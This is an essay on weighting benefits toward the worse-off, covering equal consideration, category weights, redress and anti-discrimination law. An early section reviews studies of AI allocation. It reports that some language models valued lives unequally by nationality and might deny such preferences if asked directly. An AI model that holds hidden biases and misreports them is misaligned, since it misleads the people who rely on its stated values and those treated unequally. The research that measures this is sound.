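In a game that hands out resources, people may choose the rule that helps the worst-off because extra resources do more good for someone who has few. This would be a reason for an income weight, and utilitarians could choose the same rule. A veil of ignorance makes people's choices more impartial, but we still can't tell whether they chose the rule for this reason or because they give extra weight to the wellbeing of the worst-off.

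### When nobody sets the weight

A developer can also ask a language model to make an allocation without saying how to treat the worse-off. The model's answers will then follow some pattern that nobody chose, and several studies have tried to identify it.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 the same problems that an earlier study had given to people. Each problem was to divide a few indivisible goods, sometimes with money, between people who valued them differently. The researchers asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest division.

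People often chose divisions that left everyone about equally well off. The models rarely did unless the division also met another standard, such as nobody preferring someone else's share. Most models also failed to use money to even out the results. But when given a list of possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one. A developer who had tested these two models in only one of these ways would have misjudged how they behave in the other.

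The change may reflect difficulty in finding an equal division rather than a different view of fairness. The researchers also found that the models tended to maximise total benefit when the prompt didn't ask for fairness, and that telling a model to care about a particular kind of fairness didn't reliably make it divide the goods that way.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on a longer task. Each model assigned a series of questions to 12 smaller language models of varying ability, and each assignment stood for a chance to work. Giving most of the questions to the most capable smaller models produced more correct answers for the computing cost, but left the others with little to do. The table shows some of the results. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality,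 so 1 means every smaller model got the same number of questions.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Rule: fewest questions so far | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Rule: most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, but the figures are also consistent with the models simply allocating poorly. Grok 4's allocations were barely more efficient than random choice and much less equal. No model came close to the efficiency of the simple rule in the last row, so all of them fall short by utilitarian standards. Random choice also beat 15 of the 20 models on the combined score, which multiplies equality by efficiency.

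The recipients were computer programs, so the study doesn't show how the models would treat people, and counting questions doesn't measure anyone's well-being. The study is more useful as evidence that the allocations were easy to shift. Models favoured efficiency more when their output length was limited, and allocated more equally when the prompt contained threats or temptations. The weight such a system gives the worse-off can therefore depend on the wording of a prompt written for another purpose.

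### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result of this kind comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from a terminal illness. They gave each outcome a utility that best explained the choices, then fitted a curve for each country:

U = a × ln(N) + b

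Here N is the number of people saved, and a and b are estimated separately for each country. Setting two countries' utilities equal gives an exchange rate between their lives. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life. Asking the model directly about any such preference might produce a denial.

The curve can turn a slight preference between countries into a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (the difference between their b values / a). With a difference of 2.3, the rate is 10 when a = 1 and 100 when a = 0.5. A low a means that the model's choices depend little on how many people are saved, so a rate of 10 could come from a strong preference between countries or from a weaker one combined with a low a.

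The result also depends on how the options are worded. The original question was which state of the world the model would prefer, and it didn't specify that the people in the other option would die. When a critic reran the experiment with this stated, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. One of the original researchers replied that the question was deliberately about states of the world rather than exclusive choices. He added that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

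In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on similar choices. They put each choice inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed across tasks, but the ratios between their utilities varied. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, and for one pair in ten it was more than 20 times the smallest. Rankings of human lives in different regions were among the less stable. The monetary value the models placed on a life varied by a factor of nearly two.

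These ratios aren't numbers of lives, so we can't divide the original 10 by 2.47. Trhlik and colleagues also didn't retest GPT-4o. Their results still count against treating any exchange rate as a fixed property of a model. They also found that asking with no task, as the original study did, often gave unusual results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found similar instability in surveys of models' cultural values, where small changes in method could change the results considerably.

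The direction of the bias has persisted more than its size. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* used a similar method on newer models and found only one that treated people roughly equally across race and sex. The same objections apply to that method, so the finding justifies further testing but does not measure how the models would act.

In the original results, according to Arctotherium, GPT-4o ranked Nigerian, Pakistani and Indian lives first and American lives last. This ranking is a category weight based on nationality rather than a priority for the worse-off, so it would favour a rich Nigerian over a destitute American. The question was also about saving lives and did not specify how well off the people were.

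Dollar values are even harder to interpret. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares GDP with the dollar offers that models associate with an hour's delay in different countries. Lower offers in poorer countries could come from a bias against their people, or from counting everyone's time equally, since a payment proportional to income does the same amount of good everywhere if η = 1.

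A developer who wants a particular weight therefore can't rely on a model to have it, or to keep it when the task changes. It is safer to have the model estimate how well off people are and how much they would benefit, and to apply the weight in a separate formula that the developer can publish and others can dispute.

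## Whether unequal weights are compatible with equal consideration

People can see from a published formula how much a benefit to them counts. Someone who learns that a benefit to her counts a quarter as much as the same benefit to her neighbour may ask whether the system gives her interests equal consideration. Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that it should, but they mean different things by the term.

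### Three readings

On the strictest reading of equal consideration, like interests get equal weight. Singer (2011) argues in *Equality and Its Implications* that the reason to relieve a pain is that pain is bad, whoever feels it. A worse pain counts for more only because it is worse. After an earthquake, rescuers might treat an injured doctor first so that she can help other victims, but her own pain still "counts only once and with no added weighting".

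Singer doesn't base this principle on a claim that people are in fact equal. People differ in intelligence, strength and kindness, so a principle based on such qualities would give us no grounds to object to enslaving everyone who scores low on an intelligence test. He concludes that our readiness to consider people's interests shouldn't depend on their abilities or other characteristics, apart from having interests at all. Being badly off is also a characteristic, so his wording seems to rule out a priority weight.

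Social choice theorists use a weaker condition, anonymity, which requires that the value of an outcome stay the same if two people trade places. Arneson similarly defines an impartial ranking as one that never ranks an outcome higher because a particular person or group does better in it, if those people are the same in all relevant respects as the people who do better in the alternative. Arneson thinks a person's level of well-being is relevant, and he calls priority impartial because it gives equal weight to identical gains for people who are equally well off.

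The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1976) proposes a third reading in *The DeFunis Case*. He distinguishes equal treatment, which means an equal share of some opportunity or burden, from treatment as an equal, which means the same respect and concern. He imagines having only one dose of a drug left for two children with the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would give the children equal chances but wouldn't show them equal concern. Dworkin concludes that treatment as an equal is fundamental and requires equal treatment only in some cases, such as voting.

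Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and equal concern answers an objection to favouring people who start from a lower level. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, see an inherent conflict between equal treatment and equal outcomes, because levelling out people's starting positions often means putting those who start lower first. In their algorithm, people take turns choosing items, but only those at the lowest level choose at first, and others join once everyone below them has caught up. If A starts at 4, B starts at 20 and there are ten items worth one unit each, A gets all ten. This treats A and B unequally, but on Dworkin's view we still have to ask whether it shows B less concern.

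A policy can put someone at a disadvantage and still treat that person as an equal. It passes Dworkin's test if the gain to the community can reasonably be expected to exceed the loss and no policy without a comparable disadvantage would produce roughly the same gain. A law school that funded scholarships by charging double tuition to a few middle-class students chosen by lot would fail, because it could raise the same money by charging every student who can afford it a little more.

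Thomas Nagel proposed a more demanding version of the idea that a policy must be justifiable to each person. He compares people's claims one pair at a time and looks for the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person with the most reason to object. Dworkin allows many people's gains to outweigh one person's loss, but Nagel doesn't add gains across people. A weight can therefore be justifiable by Dworkin's standard but not by Nagel's.

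### How each weight does

| Weight | Like interests count equally | Swap test | Justifiable to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on dollars | Fails | Passes | Hard to justify to the poor without compensation |
| Income weight | Passes, if it fits the person's circumstances | Passes | Usually, by Dworkin's standard |
| Priority weight | Fails | Passes | Yes, if being worse off strengthens a claim |
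| Category weight as a proxy for level | Fails | Fails | Only if better information would cost too much |
| Category weight as redress | Fails | Passes only if past wrongs are part of a person's position | Disputed |

Income weights satisfy Singer's principle because they correct only for how much good a dollar does each person.

The correction is accurate only to the extent that people with equal incomes benefit equally from a dollar. Suppose two people each have $30,000, but one of them has to spend $10,000 on costs that come with her disability. If her remaining $20,000 buys what $20,000 would buy anyone else, a dollar to her should get about 1.76 times the weight of a dollar to the other person when η = 1.4. A formula based only on income gives both dollars the same weight, and so counts her interests for less.

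Priority weights fail Singer's test by design. With ε = 1, a small benefit to A, who is at level 4, counts as much as a benefit five times as large to B, who is at level 20, even though a unit of benefit does each of them the same amount of good.

They pass the swap test, as the two-person example shows. The options were (6, 16) and (4, 20), with A's level first.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
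|---|---|---|
| Options | (6, 16) and (4, 20) | (16, 6) and (20, 4) |
| Scores with ε = 1 | 4.56 and 4.38 | 4.56 and 4.38 |
| Who is worse off | A | B |
| Choice | (6, 16) | (16, 6) |

When the lower level moves from A to B, the larger weight moves with it. The formula would give the same results without the names. By contrast, a fixed weight of 3 for A's class changed the choice when A and B traded places.

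### Whether the swap test is enough

Utilitarians can accept that priority weights pass the swap test but deny that this amounts to equal consideration. They have a good argument, because some plainly unfair rules also pass. Suppose a formula squares each person's level before adding. It scores (6, 16) at 292 and (4, 20) at 416, so it picks the option that leaves A at 4. A small benefit at level 20 counts five times as much as one at level 4. The formula passes the swap test because the scores stay the same if A and B trade places. But it favours whoever is better off, and hardly anyone would say that it gives the worse-off person equal consideration.

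The swap test therefore doesn't distinguish priority for the worse-off from priority for the better-off. Adding the Pigou-Dalton principle would exclude the squaring rule, but the strict form of that principle already implies that benefits matter more at lower levels, which utilitarians dispute.

The utilitarian complaint is easiest to see with pain. Suppose Dolores and Felicity have equally bad toothaches, and their levels of lifetime well-being are 800 and 10,000. If the weights depend on lifetime well-being and ε = 1, relieving Felicity's toothache counts for 8% as much as relieving Dolores's. Felicity can object that her tooth hurts just as much. The formula would discount the pain of anyone else who was equally happy, but that doesn't answer her objection, which is to discounting the pain at all.

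Prioritarians reply that we owe equal concern to people, and that giving equal weight to benefits is only one account of what this involves. In Nagel's example, parents who choose the city over a suburb for their disabled child's sake don't love their healthy child less. They care equally about how both children's lives go, and the disabled child's life is going worse. A utilitarian could say that the parents are mistaken about the size of the benefits, but not that they have shown the healthy child no concern.

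Persson (1993), in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, makes a related objection using one of Singer's own cases. An accident victim, A, has already lost a leg and will lose a toe from the other foot without treatment. Another victim, B, will lose a leg without treatment, and there are supplies for only one of them. Singer would save B's leg, although this widens the gap between the two. Persson allows that this decision may be right, but he objects to the general rule behind it, which is to help whoever would gain more, even if the difference in gain is tiny and that person is already far better off. He thinks a principle of equality shouldn't have this result.

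Most prioritarians would also save the leg. Suppose losing a leg takes someone from 100 to 60, and losing a toe as well takes them to 57. Treating A leaves both at 60, while treating B leaves A at 57 and B at 100. The isoelastic function favours saving the toe only if ε is above about 14.5. The two views conflict in less extreme cases, such as a choice between giving 10 units to someone at 10 and giving 10.1 units to someone at 100. Singer's principle favours the person at 100, whereas the isoelastic function favours the person at 10 even when ε is very small.

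Singer calls his principle a minimal one and says that a more thoroughgoing egalitarianism would be hard to justify. The principle usually narrows gaps anyway, because money and food do more for people who have little. Persson accepts this but thinks equality shouldn't depend on it. He argues that it is just for people's lives to be equally good for them unless they deserve otherwise, and that nobody deserves otherwise, since everything we do ultimately results from causes we didn't choose. He admits that he can't prove the first premise. Because pure equality would allow levelling down, he combines it with benevolence, and says the result seems the same in practice as giving priority to the worse-off.

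Many people will reject Persson's claim that nobody deserves anything. A prioritarian can rely instead on the weaker claim that people like Dolores aren't to blame for being badly off. Arneson sets blame aside when he introduces the priority view, though he also considers adding extra weight for people who deserve it. A weight for desert could also pass the swap test, if a person's conduct counts as part of the position that gets swapped.

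Priority weights are easiest to defend on the grounds that they can be justified to each person. An agency that helps Dolores can tell Felicity that Felicity will still be much better off than Dolores. If it helps Felicity, it has to tell Dolores that someone with a far better life would enjoy the benefit more. The first explanation seems easier to accept, but it relies on comparing two people, while Parfit's version of priority depends only on each person's own level of well-being. This defense fits Nagel's comparison of claims, or Buchak's rank weights, more closely. It also doesn't support priority weights in the single-person gamble, where nobody else has a competing claim.

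### How equal weights can show unequal concern

Equal weights don't guarantee treatment as an equal either. Utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer seem to treat everyone fairly, because they weigh each preference only by its strength, no matter whose it is. Dworkin thinks they undermine this equality if they also count what he calls external preferences, which are people's preferences about what others get.

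Suppose a single dose of medicine would give a Black patient 10 units of benefit or a White patient 6. Fifty healthy bystanders are racists, and each gets 0.1 units of satisfaction if the White patient receives the dose. The total is 10 units if the Black patient gets it and 6 + 5 = 11 if the White patient does. Although every unit has a weight of 1 and the sum passes the swap test, which depends only on the numbers, the Black patient loses the medicine because other people think less of him.

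Well-meaning external preferences can also lead to double counting. If people who don't swim support a new swimming pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer's wish counts once for the swimmer and again for the admirer. Theatre-goers without admirers are then at a disadvantage, even if they want a new theatre just as much.

Dworkin's remedy is to count only what people want for themselves, but he concedes that we often can't separate this from what they want for others. A White student's wish for White classmates is about his own life, but it may rest on contempt for Black people. Dworkin concludes that where prejudice against a group is widespread, an argument from total satisfaction can fairly justify putting that group at a disadvantage only if it would also have worked without the prejudice.

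This matters for any system that learns from people's choices. In the kidney study described earlier, every participant judged what should happen to someone else, so all the preferences were external in Dworkin's sense. Pooling them with equal weights gives the participants an equal say but doesn't guarantee the patients equal concern. A developer has to check that separately, for example by testing whether the learned rule changes its choice when only a patient's race changes.

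The test would detect direct favouritism but not a preference hidden in another feature, such as a patient's neighbourhood. A simpler safeguard is to ask people to judge only features that could justify a claim, such as how long a patient has waited, though someone must still decide beforehand which features those are.

### Category weights as proxies

Category weights are the hard case, because they treat people at the same level differently, often only for want of information about individuals.

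Suppose two areas have 100 people each. In the first, 70 people are at level 4 and 30 are at level 16. In the second, 20 are at level 4 and 80 are at level 16. The average levels are 7.6 and 13.6. If the agency applies ε = 1 to these averages, a benefit to anyone in the first area counts 13.6 / 7.6 ≈ 1.79 times as much as the same benefit to anyone in the second.

| Resident | Weight from the area's average | Weight from the person's own level |
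|---|---|---|
| First area, level 4 | 0.132 | 0.250 |
| First area, level 16 | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Second area, level 4 | 0.074 | 0.250 |
| Second area, level 16 | 0.074 | 0.063 |

A well-off resident of the first area therefore gets 1.79 times the weight of a badly-off resident of the second. Weights based on each resident's own level would instead give the badly-off resident 4 times the weight of the well-off one.

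The area weights may still be much better than no weights. Suppose the agency has 90 places on a programme, each of which would give anyone the same small benefit. The last column gives the total of those benefits, using weights based on people's own levels.

| Rule | Places for people at 4 | Places for people at 16 | Priority-weighted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 200 | About 40 | About 50 | 13.2 |
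| Area weights, then a lottery within the first area | 63 | 27 | 17.4 |
| People's own levels | 90 | 0 | 22.5 |

Area weights give 70% of the places to badly-off people, compared with 45% under a lottery. But 27 well-off people in the first area get places, while none of the 20 badly-off people in the second area does.

Dworkin's standard for treatment as an equal suggests that disadvantaging those 20 people is acceptable only if the agency can show them that it couldn't have achieved roughly the same gain without doing so. In this example, knowing everyone's level would make the places worth so much more that the agency could give up as many as 20 of its 90 places to pay for the assessment and still achieve more than it would with the area weights. That is about a tenth of the cost of a place for each person assessed. The area weights are hard to defend if a check of existing tax records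 would be enough, but they may be the best option if the agency would have to make a long home visit to every household.

Assessing everybody is expensive, and an application form can put off people who are ill or can't read well, who may be the people the agency most wants to reach. But an agency that relies on areas can let people elsewhere present evidence of their own circumstances. Such an appeal is much cheaper than assessing everybody, and gives a badly-off resident of the second area a way to qualify. It works best for people who know about it, so the agency should expect it to correct only some of the errors.

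The area should also stop affecting the weight once the agency knows a person's level. If living in a deprived area makes life worse, for instance through pollution or poor schools, the measure of how well off its residents are should include those effects. A designer who wants to keep the area weight after including them must have a reason other than the person's level.

This problem does not arise when the benefit goes to a whole area. Suppose the agency can open a clinic in only one of the two areas, and the clinic would give every resident there the same small benefit. The residents' own weights add up to 19.4 in the first area and 10.0 in the second. The first area therefore has the stronger claim by 1.94 to 1, slightly more than the ratio based on averages, and each person still counts according to their own level. The agency can tell the badly-off people in the second area that their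 claims had full weight and that more people had the same claim in the first area.

### Protected groups as proxies

The arithmetic is the same if the categories are racial groups or sexes instead of areas, but there is more reason for caution. People usually can't leave these groups, and institutions have often used a group's average against its members. Baumann describes an algorithm at Austria's public employment service that scored job seekers on their employment prospects. It systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes.

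The same predictions could have increased their access if the service had given priority to people with poor prospects. Whether using a protected characteristic helps or harms a group therefore depends on what the system does with the prediction. In both cases, an older woman with excellent prospects gets a score that partly reflects other people's prospects. Singer notes that differences between individuals cut across racial boundaries, which is also why race is a poor indicator of how well off someone is.

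A correction to a faulty measurement can look like a category weight without being one. Dworkin considers a law school that gives aptitude tests less weight for certain minority applicants because the tests have been found to measure their ability less well. Suppose a test understates one group's ability by five points. Adding five points to that group's scores makes equal ability count equally, so it serves Singer's principle. The algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for illness needed this kind of correction, and measuring illness directly would provide it without reference to race.

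Dworkin adds that a school would be devious if it deliberately used this technique to get the same result as an open preference. A developer can guard against suspicion of doing this by basing the correction on evidence about the measure's errors, not on the share of places each group should get. The correction should then shrink if the measure becomes more accurate, regardless of how the shares change.

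### Category weights as redress

Some people defend group weights as redress for past wrongs. This defence depends on what happened to people, not on how well off they are now. Someone at level 16 can have a claim to redress, and someone at level 4 may have none, so it isn't an error if the weights don't follow people's levels.

Such a weight fails the swap test if A and B trade only their present levels, because the extra weight stays with A, but it passes if they also trade histories, because the weight then moves to B. Swapping histories too seems fair if the claim rests on having suffered a wrong, since anyone with the same history would have the same claim. But the weight must then go to the people who suffered the wrong, and group membership may be an imprecise record of who they are. A group weight gives the same advantage to members the wrong never affected, and gives nothing to outsiders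 who suffered from it just as much.

A weight is also an awkward way to compensate people for an injustice. Suppose three people each lost three units of well-being to the same injustice, and an agency responds by weighting benefits to them 50% more. The first is applying for something worth six units, so the weight adds three units to her claim. The second is applying for something worth one unit, so the weight adds only half a unit. The third isn't applying for anything and gets nothing. The weight also continues until someone removes it, even if the people it favors have already been fully compensated.

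Direct compensation avoids these problems when the institution knows whom it wronged. For example, a health system that used the cost-based algorithm could look for patients whose illness should have qualified them for extra help and offer it to them now. If the algorithm had mostly passed over Black patients, they would receive most of this help, but no patient's priority would depend on race. Group weights are more plausible as redress when a wrong affected nearly everyone in a group and the records no longer show how much each person lost.

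Critics of redress object that the people it burdens usually did nothing wrong. Dworkin defended racial preferences in admissions by appealing to their future effects rather than to redress. *More Equal Than Others* (Gordon 1998), a hostile review of his work, quotes him calling it a mistake to suppose "that one race owes another compensation".

Dworkin developed it for the case of DeFunis, a Jewish applicant whom the University of Washington Law School turned down. The school considered applicants from several minority groups separately, and would have admitted a member of one of those groups with his grades and test scores. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the policy was lawful, because a lower court had ordered the school to admit DeFunis and he was going to graduate. Dworkin argued that the policy could improve legal services for Black communities, enrich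 classroom discussion and reduce differences in wealth and power between racial groups.

Dworkin argues that the school hadn't treated DeFunis as less than an equal. Nobody has a right to a place at law school, and the school also rejects applicants for lower test scores, which isn't a punishment for anything they did. Rejecting DeFunis and rejecting those applicants both disadvantage some people for the sake of a social goal. Dworkin contrasts this with Heman Sweatt, whom the University of Texas Law School rejected in 1946 because he was Black. Texas could defend segregation only by appealing to other people's preferences, such as those of law firms whose clients wouldn't accept Black lawyers, and those preferences depended on prejudice.

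Gordon finds it absurd to say that White applicants owe nothing but may still lose their places, and to call this equal concern. Dworkin's comparison with test scores is a fair reply, since applicants with low scores don't owe anything either. The reply is weaker when people have a claim to the benefit. A patient who needs treatment can reasonably expect a hospital to respond to her illness, so she has a stronger complaint than DeFunis if someone less ill is treated first because of race.

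Others doubted whether officials could apply his test. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books* about the essay, the lawyer Michael Winger said that philosophers might follow Dworkin's reasoning safely, but he would rather courts didn't try. This worry is serious for software because a formula contains a weight but not the reason for it, and the same weight could come from concern for equality or from contempt for the group that loses.

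A forward-looking argument also makes the weight depend on evidence. Dworkin accepts that preferential treatment might fail to produce a more equal society, and mentions the fear that it reinforces a sense of inferiority or encourages prejudice. A designer who relies on his argument needs to say what the weight should achieve, and to remove it if it doesn't work or is no longer needed. A designer who justifies the weight as redress would instead remove it once the past wrong has been put right.

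### What American law allows

American law restricts weights based on race or sex, whichever group they favour, though it was once more permissive. In *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld racial quotas in a private employer's training programme. The Federalist Society's *Is Dworkin’s Definition of Discrimination Dead?* recounts that the majority approved of plans "designed to eliminate conspicuous racial imbalance in traditionally segregated job categories", while Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that the Civil Rights Act prohibited them.

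Later law is much more restrictive. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A developer who adds a group weight to a hiring score risks violating this rule, even with evidence that the test understates the group's ability. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a programme like the one DeFunis challenged would almost certainly be unlawful today.

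In June 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the US Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof in employment discrimination cases. A White or male applicant who loses a job because of a category weight can therefore sue on the same terms as anyone else.

Disability and age are partial exceptions. The Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't let people without a disability sue because an employer treated a disabled person better. Federal law on age discrimination at work protects older workers from being passed over for younger ones, but doesn't protect younger workers from being passed over for older ones. A weight that favours disabled or older workers therefore carries less risk under federal employment discrimination law than one that favours a racial group.

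Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally, without sufficient justification. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority. Boehmer and Kreisel cite the order as a recent example of the conflict between equal treatment and equal outcomes. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules.

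Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Civil Rights Act, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. But developers now face less federal pressure to look for gaps between groups, and more legal risk if they close those gaps with explicit group weights.

Weights based on an individual's income or severity of illness avoid most of this risk, because they don't use race or sex. They can still change how much each group gains, as the Swiss employment data showed. That alone doesn't make them a racial classification, though a court might examine an agency more closely if it chose its measure of need to reach a racial target.

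### What European law allows

European Union law prohibits discrimination but lets member states take positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has limited such measures in cases about public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in areas where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because officials had to assess every candidate individually and could set the preference aside. A fixed weight in an automated system that makes no such assessment looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

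Data protection law adds a separate restriction. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, with some exceptions. For fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, the only exceptions are the person's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. Sex and age don't count as sensitive data, so the GDPR restricts a weight based on them less than one based on ethnicity, although discrimination law still applies.

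These limits can make it hard to find out whether a system treats groups differently. The EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that they follow safeguards and that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. The package containing this proposal was amended and took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

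A developer who is allowed to use ethnicity data to test a model would need a separate legal basis to use it in decisions about people, including as a weight in the live system. If testing showed that the model served one ethnic group badly, the developer might have to fix the problem with better training data or a better measure of need instead.
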